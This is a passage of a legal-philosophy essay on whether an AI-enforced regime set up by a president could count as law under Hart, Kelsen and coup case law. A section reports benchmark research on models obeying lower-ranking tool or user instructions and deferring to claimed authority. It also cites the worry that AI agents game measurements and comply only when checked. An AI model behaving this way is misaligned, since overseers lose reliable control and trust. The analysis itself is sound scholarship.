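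The president could solve the problem by winning over the public. Hart says that in a simple society without officials, the group must widely accept the rules, since nobody else can. If most shopkeepers came to regard the president's decrees as a standard, and blamed neighbours who ignored them, the republic would resemble Rex's kingdom after its people had accepted his right to rule. A strict reader might insist that public acceptance cannot replace acceptance by officials. Even if it can, the president would need more public support than a dictator with loyal human judges, because the dictator's subjects only have to obey.

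A few human judges would be an easier solution. Hart names no minimum number, so on Raz's view three might be enough for a country of millions, provided that the machines carried out their rulings and the judges accepted the constitution for some reason other than fear. The judges would also have to be ready to object when one of them, or the president, treated an unsigned draft as law.

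## Can a machine accept the rule of recognition?

If the president's machines could accept the constitution themselves, he could have his officials built instead of winning over three judges or a street full of shopkeepers. Whether they can depends on what acceptance is. Hart describes it partly by what people do and partly by their attitude in doing it.

### The parts of acceptance

In *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, Shapiro argues that Hart's internal point of view is the practical attitude of accepting a rule, which means being committed to acting on it and judging conduct by it. Many readers instead take the term to mean the way a legal system looks to anyone who lives under it. Shapiro objects that this would include a man who obeys only to avoid punishment, whose outlook Hart wanted to contrast with acceptance.

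This attitude need not include moral approval, so even a judge who works only for her salary can have it. Shapiro concludes that people can acquire the disposition for any reason, and that others can instil it in them. This conclusion helps the president because it doesn't rule out an attitude that comes from training.

Take again the rule that a decree is law only if the president has signed and published it. A human judge who accepts this rule would show it in several ways:

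| Part of acceptance | What the judge does | Behaviour or attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Regular conformity | Applies signed decrees and sets unsigned drafts aside | Behaviour |
| Criticism of deviation | Rebukes a colleague who has enforced a draft | Behaviour |
| Self-criticism | Admits that she once enforced a draft herself, and corrects the ruling | Behaviour |
| Normative language | Says that courts "must" ignore drafts and that enforcing one is "wrong" | Behaviour |
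| Treating the rule as a reason | Sets the draft aside because it is unsigned | Attitude |

An observer could record all of this except the attitude of acceptance, which for Hart separates a rule from a habit. People can share a habit without noticing it, and Shapiro notes that nobody normally reproaches himself for not saying "um" often enough. We infer the attitude of human judges from their behaviour, since it is hard to see why else they would behave this way for years. The inference is weaker for a machine whose makers trained it to behave this way.

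A machine that fines shopkeepers responds to breaches of the curfew, but Hart's second condition concerns the rule that determines which decrees are law. To show that it accepts that rule, the machine would have to criticize another machine for enforcing a curfew that was never signed.

Baurmann (2009), in *The Internal Point of View as a Rational Choice?*, divides the attitude further. People must understand the rule as a standard, want others to follow it and want to follow it themselves. A person can want others to follow a rule without wanting to follow it himself, as when a driver who speeds wants others to keep to the limit. Baurmann also says that a rule on a blackboard becomes a social fact only when somebody wants people to act on it. By this standard, a machine does not accept the constitution just by storing it. It would also have to want people to act on it, which is close to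 the act of will that Kelsen required for making a norm.

*Artificial intelligence and the model of rules* (Canalli, 2023) considers whether an AI could in theory do the legal reasoning that human judges do. *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Avery, 2026) examines whether law made by AI can keep the normative legitimacy of law made by people. Neither question settles whether a machine can accept the rule of recognition, because a brilliant lawyer can reject a constitution and a judge can accept one that has no legitimacy.

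### The case against machine officials

The legal scholar Brian Sheppard discussed Hart's critical attitude in "Warming Up to Inscrutability", a 2018 article about machines that would issue legal directives tailored to each person. According to Stern's *Introduction* to the journal issue containing the article (2018), Sheppard thought a machine probably could not adopt this attitude, because it would pursue whatever goal its makers had specified and could not step outside the system to revise that goal.

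This seems to be a stricter test for a machine than Hart sets for a judge. A judge who would never consider changing the constitution can still accept it and criticise colleagues who depart from it.

Sheppard has a better argument about reasons, which Knowlton quotes in a note to *HLA Hart's Concept of Law and the Problem with Computerized Officials*. Sheppard says that acknowledging a reason requires at least some capacity to disregard it, weigh it against other reasons or follow it, and he thinks machines lack this capacity. A locked till, for example, does not treat the curfew as a reason for staying shut. If the president built judges that could not enforce an unsigned decree, they would be more reliable than human judges. But like the till, they would be unable to do otherwise, so by Sheppard's argument they would not be treating the missing signature as a reason.

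In an essay she wrote as a law student at the University of Ottawa, Sonia Knowlton argues that people accept a rule either because they take the internal point of view or because they fear the consequences of breaking it. She assumes that machines feel no fear. She also thinks they cannot take the internal point of view, because Hart requires self-criticism and a machine cannot reflect on its own conduct. When a machine-learning system makes a wrong prediction, she says, somebody outside it has to point out the mistake.

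The essay misstates Hart in two places. It says that citizens must accept the primary rules, whereas Hart requires only that they obey them. It also says that fear can lead people to accept the rules, although on Shapiro's account a person who cares only about sanctions does not accept them. Neither mistake much weakens her main argument, which is about officials and self-criticism.

Knowlton describes a machine legislature that watches how people behave and turns a practice into law when most people follow it and react with hostility to those who don't. She argues that it would never understand why people follow the practice. She borrows Hart's example of a red traffic light, which an outside observer can treat as a sign that cars will probably stop, while drivers treat it as a reason to stop.

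The example shows that predicting conduct differs from accepting a rule, but it depends on the machine being designed to predict conduct. A machine judge could instead take the constitution as its premise and decide a shopkeeper's case from it. It would then be using the rule as officials do, rather than describing how others use it. This would not prove that the machine accepted the rule, but Knowlton's comparison with an outside observer would no longer fit.

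### How language models handle conflicting rules

Knowlton's claim about self-criticism is older than current language models. A chatbot asked to check its last answer will often list faults that nobody has pointed out to it. Machines can therefore produce at least the outward form of self-criticism. It is less clear how accurate this criticism is, or how often a model would offer it unasked.

Researchers have tested more thoroughly whether models respect a ranking of instructions. Developers generally want a model to put the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions of the business that deploys it, above users' requests, and users' requests above any instructions it finds in an email or on a web page. This ranking is a little like a rule of recognition, because an instruction's authority depends on where it comes from.

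In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), who work for the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions of different rank. They ran each configuration five times. In one type of test, the system prompt forbids a word such as "example", and the user either asks for the word directly or asks for "a couple of examples". Fixed checks and language models acting as judges determined whether each response passed.

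The models' overall scores ranged from 32.9 to 97.8 per cent. On average, models followed the higher-ranking instruction in 84.6 per cent of conflicts between the system prompt and a user, but in only 69.6 per cent of conflicts where the lower-ranking instruction came from a tool, such as an email reader. In the conflicts with users, models did worst at obeying restrictions on which tools they could use, which should worry a president who needs AI systems to stay within their powers.

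The best of these models conform regularly enough to satisfy any sensible reading of Hart's first component, at least on tests of this kind, but the worst plainly don't. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found a similar spread among eight models. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and others favoured neither. The conflicts in that study concerned formatting, vocabulary and style, so the results may not carry over to anything as serious as a disputed decree.

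Models may also respond to the wrong signs of authority. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites experiments in which models gave more weight to claims of social authority or expertise than to formal markers of priority. A machine judge with this weakness might enforce an unsigned draft because the covering message sounded as if it came from a chief justice. Human officials have similar weaknesses. One of Howarth and Stark's interviewees obeyed an order with no legal basis once he had it in writing.

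A judge has to recognise a violation before she can criticise it. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports five experiments on this ability. In at least some language models, judgments about whether somebody had broken a rule depended on the rule's wording and purpose in much the way that human judgments do. The pattern held for newly written cases and when the researchers changed the wording of the system prompt. Such a model might well recognise why the pharmacist's case is hard.

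Strict formal rules can be harder for models. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025), a study of the intricate rules for American legal citations, concludes that models are weakest at following rules character by character through complicated exceptions. A rule of recognition may be formal in this way. If a curfew decree needs a signature, a serial number and publication in the right gazette, a model could explain the curfew's purpose sensibly and still overlook that the decree had never been published.

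*IH-Benchmark* gives the model only one user request per task, so it cannot show whether a model that broke a rule would admit the lapse when a user pointed it out. The tests also do not establish that a model treats a rule as a reason for acting. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, distinguishes an AI agent that behaves lawfully from one that sees itself as bound by duty, and calls the second "a tall order". He adds that AI agents tend to find shortcuts that satisfy a measurement without achieving its purpose. A machine judge might therefore learn to respect the signature requirement only when somebody is likely to check, as a frightened official might.

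### Would pretended acceptance be enough?

The inner life of a machine would matter less if officials could accept a rule by pretending to accept it. Baude and Sachs (2023) defend a view of this kind in *The Official Story of the Law*. They imagine that all American judges belong to a secret society, the Illuminati, and decide cases by its hidden directives while citing the Constitution in public. Soviet judges did something similar in reality, taking instructions from party officials by telephone and then making up legal reasons for the public.

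Baude and Sachs think that the Constitution would still be the law in their example, because the judges maintain it as a shared standard. The judges cite it, criticise anyone who openly departs from it and acknowledge such criticism from others. Baude and Sachs compare the judges to a card player with an ace up his sleeve, who does not intend to follow the rules but still needs everybody to treat them as the rules of the game. They also describe a group of students who all secretly dislike heavy drinking but still have a rule in favour of it, because they criticise anyone who drinks too little.

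The legal scholar Mikołaj Barczentewicz disagrees. He argues that people who genuinely accept a rule are disposed to follow it and to blame those who break it, while the Illuminati only act as if they blamed rule-breakers. On his view, the secret directives are the law because the judges are more deeply committed to them. A machine might be disposed to follow a rule, but it is harder to say that it blames anyone who breaks one.

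If Baude and Sachs are right, much of the case against machines is weaker. A machine judge that publicly rebukes another for enforcing a draft may do what the practice requires, whether or not it feels anything. Their reasoning also helps the president. They think the concept of a social rule is useful because it makes a group's behaviour intelligible, and a machine court's rulings might be much easier to understand through the constitution it cites than through the billions of numbers inside a model.

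But Baude and Sachs still require some sort of mind. They distinguish the card cheat from an actor who plays a card cheat on stage. The actor may say the same words, but only the cheat intends the other players to believe his claims about the game and to recognise that he intends it. So a machine would need intentions of this kind, even if it needed no sincere commitment.

A recorded announcement that passengers must stand clear of the doors contains normative language but intends nothing. A language model is a harder case because it can answer objections, apply a rule to a new case and change its ruling when somebody points out a mistake. Whether these abilities amount to intending to be believed is a disputed question about minds, and the model's rulings alone are not enough to settle it.

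The legal philosopher Adam Perry offers an easier standard, under which people can share in a social rule if they have an attitude that leads them to act as they would if they believed in it. This standard would suit a machine better, although it still requires an attitude. Baude and Sachs reject it as too weak because an actor on stage would meet it.

Which constitution the president's machines cite also matters. If they publicly upheld the old one but secretly took his orders, they would resemble the Illuminati, and Baude and Sachs would presumably say that the old constitution was still the law. The machines' secret loyalty might help him take power, but on their view it would not help him replace the legal order.

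### The president can retrain his judges

Suppose machines can have the attitude that accepting the rule of recognition requires. Suppose also that a machine judge refuses to enforce a curfew because the president forgot to sign it. The president has the judge retrained overnight. In the morning it enforces the same unsigned curfew and criticises any machine that still refuses.

None of the writers above discusses this case. An attitude that came from training can still count as acceptance. Human judges learn to accept a constitution at law school and from their colleagues, and on Shapiro's reading it doesn't matter why they accept it. It also doesn't matter that the attitude can change, since human judges sometimes change their minds about what the constitution requires.

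A dictator can also replace human judges who displease him, but a dismissed judge may still believe that the curfew is invalid, and she can tell people so. Her former colleagues know why she had to leave. Retraining a machine may leave nobody in the courts who holds the old view, and it can change the machine's conduct without giving it a reason to change.

Researchers can already change, on a small scale, which source of instructions a model follows without persuading it of anything. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, usually follows the user when the user's request conflicts with the system prompt. *How Language Models Choose Sides* reports that the model's internal activity can be used to predict which instruction it will follow, and that altering this activity raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13.2 to 53.0 per cent. The study tested only one model on four conflicts, and the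 researchers adjusted the model while it was running instead of retraining it.

Hart describes acceptance as a *standing* disposition. If the president changes his judges whenever they get in his way, their only lasting disposition is to follow his current wishes. He could reply that the true rule of recognition, as in Rex's kingdom, is that his word is law. The signature requirement would then be a formality he is free to ignore.

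One test of this reply is to imagine a rival who steals the access codes and retrains the machines to treat her as the source of law. Human judges who accepted the president's constitution would still consider her a usurper, even if they were too frightened to say so, but the retrained machines would classify the president as the usurper. It is hard to see how the machines ever recognised his right to make law if control of the software was enough to transfer that recognition to her.

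The objection is therefore strongest when one person can alter the machines at will. It is much weaker if the constitution permits retraining only by a published procedure and people would object if the president ignored that procedure. His power to retrain a judge would then be more like a legislature's power to change the law, because he could use it wrongly and others could say so.

### A million copies of one judge

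The president will probably not design each judge separately. He could run a million copies of the same model, and all of them might apply his constitution in the same way. Since Hart's officials must be able to criticise one another, the copies may count as only one official.

Kolt expects most AI systems that make law to use a few underlying models, so an agent drafting a statute and another deciding cases under it might share the same values and faults. He calls this risk "legal monoculture". He worries that the resulting law would be biased and brittle, but shared faults also affect whether copies can criticise one another.

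Suppose that each copy wrongly enforces one unsigned decree in ten, and that a second copy reviews every ruling. If the mistakes are random, the reviewer will catch nine in ten of them, and only one unsigned decree in a hundred will be enforced. But if the mistakes come from something every copy learned in training, the reviewer will make the same ones, and one in ten will still be enforced, even with a million copies.

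Copies can therefore correct each other's slips, but not a misunderstanding they all share. They can catch slips because different copies hear different cases and see different evidence, and even the same model can respond differently when asked twice. For example, if a shopkeeper's lawyer showed one copy the original of a decree, that copy might see that it was unsigned and tell the copy that had enforced it.

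Human judges can share a practice even when they are very similar. They may all have attended the same two universities and read the same textbooks. But each has to be persuaded separately, and a few may hold out, whereas a single software update could change a million copies of an AI system at once. Having many copies would therefore not protect the president's constitution from the president.

He could instead use models from several developers. They would be more likely to detect each other's mistakes, and nobody could change them all with one update. But the eight models in *How Language Models Choose Sides* differed on whether the system prompt should prevail over the user, and a court of such models might give shopkeepers contradictory orders. The president would have to train them to agree on the rule without making them so alike that they could no longer correct one another.

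### Human ministers and human programmers

In the second arrangement, Raz's focus on courts remains a problem for the president if his machine judges cannot accept the constitution. Knowlton suggests also treating the programmers as officials, who could reflect and criticise on behalf of their machines. But she notes that the legal system would then still need human officials.

The president might be content with that, since a few dozen engineers are easier to manage than a judiciary. But writing the signature requirement into a program doesn't show that an engineer accepts it, because he may write whatever his manager tells him to. To accept it, he would have to treat it as a standard for everybody in his position and object if a colleague quietly removed it. The engineers would also have to do this as part of a public practice. If nobody outside the building knew what test the machines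 applied, it could hardly be the "public, common standard" that Hart has in mind. And on Raz's view, the engineers would probably count only if they took some real part in deciding what the law was, rather than maintaining the equipment.

If machines can accept rules, the second arrangement has a much better chance of meeting Hart's second condition. A machine judge could refuse to apply a minister's unsigned regulation, and the minister could admit the mistake and sign it. The ministers could also insist that nobody retrain the judges except by the published procedure. That would give the judges' acceptance some stability, and the ministers would supply criticism from outside the group of identical copies. The arrangement could then meet the condition even on Raz's view, provided that the ministers did these things and were not merely afraid of the president.

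The third arrangement has no ministers or engineers. If the machines cannot accept the rule of recognition, the difficulties of a state with one official remain. If they can, the president is no longer the only one who can accept the rule, but he is the only human in the state who can decide when to retrain the machines, and retraining may change every copy.

He could reduce the problem by leaving the machines' standards alone and letting the machines correct him. Suppose a machine refuses to collect fines under an unsigned curfew, and he gives way and signs a new one for the following week. If this happened regularly, and if the machines had the intentions that Baude and Sachs require, he and the machines would have something like a shared practice. But he built the machines so that nobody could refuse him, and it would be strange to expect him to accept a limit on his power that he could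 remove at any time.

Baude and Sachs write that the subjects of a foreign power might regard its officials as "unpleasant robots" with mostly predictable behaviour and no inner life. Under Hart's theory, such a country can have a legal system because the subjects could be wrong about the officials. In the third arrangement, the shopkeepers could think the same of everyone who enforces the curfew, and they might be right.

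## Would an AI-enforced order pass the tests that courts have applied to coups?

Judges ruling on coups have mostly looked at the population and paid little attention to what officials think of the new constitution. Some asked only whether people obeyed the new regime and whether anyone else still claimed to govern, while others also asked whether people obeyed willingly. The president of the invented republic could probably meet the first test but would find it harder to show willingness. The best evidence that people obey willingly is that they could protest and don't, and a system that prevents protest removes that evidence.

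### Control and obedience

In *The State v Dosso* (1958), Pakistan's Supreme Court had to decide what remained of a constitution that the president had annulled. Chief Justice Muhammad Munir defined a revolution much as Kelsen did, and held that it destroys both the constitution and the validity of the legal order under it. Whether this had happened depended on "the efficacy of the change". In 1966 Uganda's prime minister took over all the powers of government, and Uganda's High Court upheld the resulting constitution in *ex parte Matovu*. Chief Justice Sir Udo Udoma found that the government was well established and had no rival. Fiji's Court of Appeal quoted both judgments in *Republic of Fiji Islands v Prasad* (2001), where it reviewed the earlier cases before adopting a much stricter test.

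According to *The Prasad Affidavits* (Edelstein, 2002), every court that adopted Kelsen's principle has required that the regime control the country, with no earlier lawful government contending for power, and that most of the population obey it. Many courts in southern Africa still followed this approach when Edelstein wrote.

The tests don't depend on how a regime secures control or why people obey, so the president would pass if the country was quiet and people followed his decrees. He might not have needed a year in control, since the court in *Dosso* ruled twenty days after the coup.

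The courts that have ruled on coups, as Edelstein describes them, require the bulk of the population to obey, while Kelsen also counts sanctions. If 950 of 1,000 shopkeepers opened illegally every night and paid the fine every morning, a court could therefore hold that the president had failed the test, even though his machines caught nearly everyone.

### Turning Kelsen's description into a rule

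Munir's reasoning follows Kelsen closely, but Kelsen was describing what lawyers presuppose when they treat an efficacious order as law, not telling judges that they must side with whoever holds power at the time of the hearing. *Dosso* is the standard example of a court using his description as a rule for deciding a case.

The *Dosso* court could not have known after twenty days whether the coup was efficacious, because efficacy depends on how people go on behaving. Edelstein cites Mahmud's observation that the court referred to no evidence for its finding of efficacy. A judge is also one of the legal organs whose conduct Kelsen would count in assessing efficacy. By announcing that a revolution has succeeded, she helps it to succeed, so she can't claim merely to be reporting a fact.

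Pakistan's Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in *Asma Jilani v Government of the Punjab* (1972). Chief Justice Hamoodur Rahman held that Islamic law was an unalterable norm for any government of Pakistan, and that a legal theory that left out just government was untenable there. Five years later, in the *Bhutto* case, Chief Justice Anwarul Haq said that a theory that excluded morality could not become "the binding rule of decision" in the country's courts. Ghana's Supreme Court had taken a related approach in 1970, when it found that the country's basic norm did not depend on the constitution the army had abrogated and so had survived the coup.

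In such a court, no level of compliance would be enough for the president, whether people or machines produced it. But the judges would need to find something in the republic's law that a revolution could not remove, and a secular republic may have nothing comparable to Islamic law in Pakistan. This approach also has a mixed record in practice. In *Jilani*, the court condemned a regime that had already fallen in 1971. In *Bhutto*, where the army was still in power, Edelstein suggests that the court took the new government's account of its takeover at face value.

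The Court of Appeal of Fiji objected on more practical grounds that Kelsen's theories "might too readily reward a usurper". A Rhodesian judge, Fieldsend, had earlier warned that nothing would encourage instability more than promising judicial support to anyone who managed to seize power. If control and obedience are enough to make an order valid, the president's decrees might become law within days of his switching on automated enforcement.

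But courts can't ignore efficacy altogether. Many governments that everyone now recognises as lawful began with a coup, and Lord Reid, a senior British judge, said that the law "must take account of that fact". He thought the difficulty was in saying how and when such a government became lawful.

### A rival who has not given up

Lord Reid gave the majority's opinion in *Madzimbamuto v Lardner-Burke*, decided in July 1968 and reported in 1969, for the Privy Council, which heard appeals from British colonies. Ian Smith's government in Southern Rhodesia had declared independence from Britain in 1965, and Stella Madzimbamuto was challenging her husband's detention. *The Privy Council and the Gentle Revolution* recounts that Smith's government no longer recognised the Privy Council's jurisdiction and sent nobody to argue its case.

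The judges accepted that Smith was in control but refused to call his government lawful, because Britain was still trying to regain power and nobody could be certain that it would fail. Lord Reid reasoned that if Smith were already the lawful ruler, the British government would be opposing the lawful ruler by asserting its own lawful right. Smith had held power for almost three years by the time of the ruling, and he kept it for about nine more.

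Suppose that a few members of the republic's dissolved legislature have escaped abroad and claim to be its government. Britain had an army and an economy, but the exiles may have neither. The president's lawyers would argue that his machines make the exiles' defeat certain. That may be wrong, because if control of the republic depends on access codes, somebody who steals them could end his rule within hours. But a court would want evidence that the exiles had some prospect of returning, and they may have none to offer.

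The Fijian judges took a broader view of what a rival is. The case arose after the head of the armed forces, Commodore Frank Bainimarama, tried to abrogate the 1997 constitution during a hostage crisis and then installed a civilian government. According to the court's summary, published by the New Zealand news site Scoop, that government's control was not in question. Yet the judges found that it had a rival, although one that had not taken up arms. The deposed ministers said they were ready to resume office, a former colleague swore that they still had the support of at least 44 of the 71 members of the lower house, and some of their supporters had gone to court.

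On that approach, the exiles might count as a rival even if they had no hope of defeating the machines. But unlike the president, the Fijian government had promised to try to restore constitutional rule if it lost the case, so the elected ministers had a realistic chance of returning to office.

The requirement also rewards repression, because a rival counts only if the court knows about it. A ruler who jails every former legislator and blocks their messages is more likely to meet the requirement than one who lets them complain. Automated surveillance would make such repression easier. To avoid rewarding it, a court would have to ask what the population thinks.

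### Does unwilling obedience count?

The clearest demand for willing acceptance comes from *Mitchell v Director of Public Prosecutions*, a Grenadian case reported in 1986. Prosecutors had charged the leaders of a military coup with murder, and the defendants argued that the court trying them was unlawful because an earlier revolutionary government had created it. Haynes, who presided over the Court of Appeal, set four conditions for recognising such a government:

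1. It is firmly established and has no rival.
2. People by and large obey it.
3. They do so because they accept and support it, and not merely out of "tacit submission to coercion or fear of force".
4. It does not appear to be oppressive and undemocratic.

Haynes added the last two because a regime could meet the others through force alone. He did not want ambitious army officers to think that a few years in power would make their rule lawful. In his view, political sovereignty lies with the people, so only their approval can turn a successful revolution into a lawful government, and the support of a majority is enough.

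His conditions carry less authority than their fame suggests. *Kelsen in the 'Grenada Court'* explains that the judges ultimately held the trial court to be unconstitutional but valid for the time being out of necessity. Another judge, Liverpool, thought the revolutionary government had become lawful.

The High Court of Lesotho took the opposite view of coercion in *Mokotso and Others v. HM King Moshoeshoe II and Others* (1988). Chief Justice Cullinan required only that the government be firmly established, with no other government opposing it, and that a majority of people by and large behave as it directs. He thought an unpopular regime would meet resistance at first and would satisfy neither condition while the resistance lasted. If people eventually acquiesced, even unwillingly, the court had to recognise the regime. Their unwillingness only meant that a settled habit of obedience would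 take longer to show.

Lesotho's Court of Appeal was similarly sceptical of Haynes's extra conditions. In *Makenete v. Lekhanya and Others* (1992), Judge Ackermann doubted that they could be reconciled with the facts of history, presumably because so many lawful states began with someone imposing rule by force. In *Valabhaji* (1981), the Seychelles Court of Appeal called acceptance or consent a "touchstone". But the court's president, Sir Michael Hogan, thought that once a regime was firmly in control, it hardly mattered whether one called it "submission" or "consent".

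The Fijian judges agreed with Haynes about coercion. They required the population's agreement, which could be tacit, and said obedience must come from popular acceptance, not submission to force. But they thought his fourth condition might go too far, because whether a regime is oppressive concerns its legitimacy, not its legality. They also declined to make respect for international human rights a separate requirement.

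Commentators disagree about how much protection this gives. George Williams, one of the lawyers for the winning side, argued that the test contained a "normative element" that would make it extremely difficult for a tyrannical regime to gain recognition. *A Victory for Democracy* replies that the judgment doesn't support this. Edelstein reads the court as making democracy a criterion of legality. The judges were more cautious, saying that a regime without elections is "less likely" to show acquiescence. This treats elections as evidence, so a tyrant whom most people genuinely supported could still pass the test.

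Whether the curfew passes depends on which view of coercion a court adopts. Of the 1,000 shopkeepers, 850 conformed without a machine stopping them, easily the majority Cullinan required. Only 200 of them closed because they agreed with the curfew. The 400 who feared the fine look like the people Haynes wanted to exclude, and the 250 who had never heard of the curfew had not accepted it.

Someone who fears a fine isn't necessarily coerced in Haynes's sense. People in democracies also pay their taxes partly because they fear a penalty, and no government could pass the test if that disqualified it. Haynes and the Fijian judges must have been concerned with why people put up with the regime, which can differ from why they follow a particular rule. A shopkeeper who closes at curfew only because of the fine may still support the president, while another who agrees with the curfew may want the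 old constitution back. Figures for one decree therefore can't establish acceptance, however precise they are.

Cullinan's view makes more sense when a regime depends on people, because lasting quiet then suggests that they have at least come to terms with it. His period of resistance is a safeguard, because the regime can't gain recognition until that period ends. If machines detected conspiracies before the members met, there might be no such period. The president could satisfy both of Cullinan's conditions in the first week, and a longer wait would show only that the machines were still working. Automated enforcement therefore seems to me to strengthen the case for requiring willing acceptance.

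Requiring acceptance would not rule out every AI-enabled seizure of power either. Forethought expects that a small group might have exclusive access to powerful persuasion tools. If the president used them to make himself popular, people would not be obeying him because of coercion or fear of force, and a judge who applied Haynes's third condition literally would have to count their support. The judges in these cases never had to consider whether acceptance counts if the ruler manufactured it.

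### The tests side by side

| Judgment | Control | No rival | Time in power | Obedience | Willing acceptance | Rights or justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dosso* and *Matovu* | Required | Required | No minimum | Required | Not required | Not required |
| *Madzimbamuto* | Not enough | Required | Three years not enough while a rival remains | Not enough | Not decided | Not decided |
| *Jilani* | Not enough | Not the main issue | Not the main issue | Not enough | One judge stressed the people's authority | Required, under Islamic law |
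| *Mitchell* (Haynes) | Required | Required | May help to show approval | Required | Required | Must not appear oppressive and undemocratic |
| *Mokotso* | Required | Required | Longer if people are unwilling | Required | Not required | Not required |
| *Prasad* | Required | Required, and a rival may be unarmed | Makes acceptance likelier | Required | Required | Not separate, but elections are strong evidence |
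| **The president's order** | Met, because machines apply his decrees | Probably met if he silences or outlasts his rivals | Met if the machines keep working | Met unless most people defy him | Not shown, because fear or prevention could explain the quiet | Probably not met, since he dissolved the legislature and rules by decree |

The president would therefore pass the tests in *Dosso*, *Matovu* and *Mokotso*. He would also pass the test in *Madzimbamuto* if nobody with a real chance was trying to remove him. He would fail Haynes's test on the last two elements, and whether he passed the Fijian test would depend on proof.

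If the regime passed the tests, recognition might apply retroactively. In *Valabhaji* the court held that recognition covers everything a regime has enacted since it took power, and Cullinan also treated a recognised regime's legislation as lawful from the start. The fines that the machines collected on the first night of the curfew would then become lawful.

### What a quiet year proves

Judges have often accepted thin evidence. In *Matovu*, the Ugandan court relied on unopposed affidavits from civil servants, and its chief justice had sworn loyalty to the new constitution just after its adoption. The court also emphasised that the people had accepted this constitution, but a commentator whom Edelstein quotes could not tell how anybody had proved it. In Rhodesia, an all-white bench ruled in Smith's favour before the case reached London. Chief Justice Beadle was satisfied that few well-informed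 people living there would deny that the territory was effectively governed, although nobody had asked the black majority.

These judges were using judicial notice, which lets a court accept a fact without evidence if it is too well known to dispute. Edelstein argues that this may be adequate for establishing who controls a country, but not what its people accept. Cullinan took judicial notice that Lesotho's 1986 coup was popular, citing jubilation in the streets among other things. Edelstein remarks that the coup's opponents may have been huddled in their homes. Four years after the coup, the army overthrew the new regime as well.

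The Court of Appeal of Fiji put the burden of proof on the government and required a high civil standard, meaning more than the bare balance of probabilities used in ordinary civil disputes. The government's evidence came almost entirely from officials, who said that the administration was working normally. Bainimarama swore that most people accepted the new government, but the judges gave his opinion no weight without facts to support it. They also learned little from tax and land registry officials carrying on as usual, because the regime had kept most of the old laws and so most people's daily lives had hardly changed.

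The lack of protest didn't help the government either, because it had restricted public meetings. A trade union leader testified that nobody was protesting because the security decree banned it. The authorities revoked a women's group's permit for a peace rally less than 48 hours before the event. When campaigners asked supporters of parliamentary democracy to wear blue, the public service commission forbade civil servants to do so. The judges said that under these conditions the government faced an "almost impossible task" in proving real acquiescence.

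The Supreme Court of Cyprus held in 1975 that silence could amount to acceptance, but only if it was "persistently long and conscious" and the conditions were right. In 1973 the chief justice of the Philippines, Roberto Concepcion, dissented in a case about whether the public had accepted a constitution under martial law. He argued that a man with a gun intimidates the people who obey him even if he never fires it. The president's machines could likewise intimidate a street of shopkeepers without fining anyone.

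Automated prevention makes a lack of protest weaker evidence that a regime is popular. To use invented figures, suppose that 90 per cent of popular regimes would get through a year without protest, but only 10 per cent of hated ones would. A judge who began by thinking a regime equally likely to be popular or hated should conclude after a quiet year that it was 90 per cent likely to be popular. If machines stopped every protest before it started, every regime would have a quiet year and the judge would stay at 50 per cent. If the machines missed some protests, so that 95 per cent of popular regimes and 85 per cent of hated ones had a quiet year, she would reach about 53 per cent. That might just satisfy the ordinary civil standard, but it would be far below the high one.

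Compliance figures are no more informative where locks close the tills, since the locks would have closed them under any regime.

If the evidence doesn't show whether people accept the regime, the side with the burden of proof loses, whether that is the president trying to prove acceptance or his opponents trying to prove its absence. Cullinan's test also puts the burden on the regime, but the president could meet it with his compliance records, because he would have to prove only that people conform.

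His opponents in court would be worse off than Chandrika Prasad, the citizen who brought the Fijian case. Prasad's side filed five volumes of affidavits, with evidence from officers of thirteen organisations, including trade unions, religious bodies and the law society, and the Fijian press could still criticise the government. In the republic such organisations might no longer exist, and their members might be too frightened to testify. The Fijian government failed to prove its case, and the judges also had a great deal of evidence against it, whereas a judge in the republic might have to decide on the burden of proof alone.

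### Evidence of acceptance

A free election is the most obvious evidence of acceptance. Haynes would have accepted a majority at a general election or in a referendum, and Hogan thought that fair elections were probably the most convincing proof. But voters must have a real alternative and believe that nobody can find out how they voted. If they think the president's cameras can trace their ballots, a 95 per cent vote for him shows only that they are complying. An election would also prove little if his own machines counted the votes and no outsider could check the count.

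He could also lift the restrictions on protest well before the hearing and let inspectors confirm that the surveillance was off. A year without protest after that would be much stronger evidence of acceptance. People who had lived under the system might not believe it was off, so fear could still explain some of the silence. Large protests would be easier to interpret than silence.

The enforcement system's records might also be useful. The Fijian court learned about suppressed dissent from witnesses who knew of revoked permits and banned meetings, whereas an automated system might record every message it blocked and every gathering it prevented. A log showing 40,000 blocked calls for a demonstration would be strong evidence against the president, but a nearly empty log would be only weak evidence for him, because people don't call for demonstrations in messages they know a machine reads.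 An independent expert would also have to establish that nobody had altered the records.

Haynes refused to rely on a mere opinion about popular support, however knowledgeable its source, and wanted facts from which the court itself could infer that support. The president could submit the system's estimate, based on everybody's private conversations, that 93 per cent of citizens support him. By Haynes's standard, this would be of little use unless the judges could examine the data and the method. Even then, people who knew that the system was listening might feign support in private as well as in public.

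People's voluntary actions reveal more about whether they accept the regime, but only if those actions bear on it. A woman who sues her landlord in the president's courts may only want her deposit back, and the Fijian judges rightly gave little weight to such everyday dealings with the state. Volunteering for his councils or defending his constitution to a neighbour would be better evidence of acceptance. A boycott of his councils, like the one in Raz's example, would suggest that people did not accept the regime.

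Witnesses from outside the government could help to explain such behaviour. A human rights delegation that visited Fiji in 2000 consulted more than 25 organisations and found little public support for the government. Edelstein would also have preferred a full trial, with witnesses cross-examined in public, to a decision based mainly on affidavits. In the republic, public testimony might expose witnesses to retaliation, and confidential interviews would be hard to arrange in a country full of microphones. Investigators could speak freely to people who had left, but those people would be disproportionately opponents.

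Fiji's government argued that no court could measure popularity on the evidence, particularly in a racially divided society. Edelstein answers that a government in such a society shouldn't gain recognition unless every racial group accepts it. This test demands more than the majority Haynes required, and some ordinary democratic governments might fail it. But the argument shows why a national average may mislead. If the president's supporters live in one region and his machines concentrate on another, a court would want to know what people in both regions think.

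### What survives if the president fails

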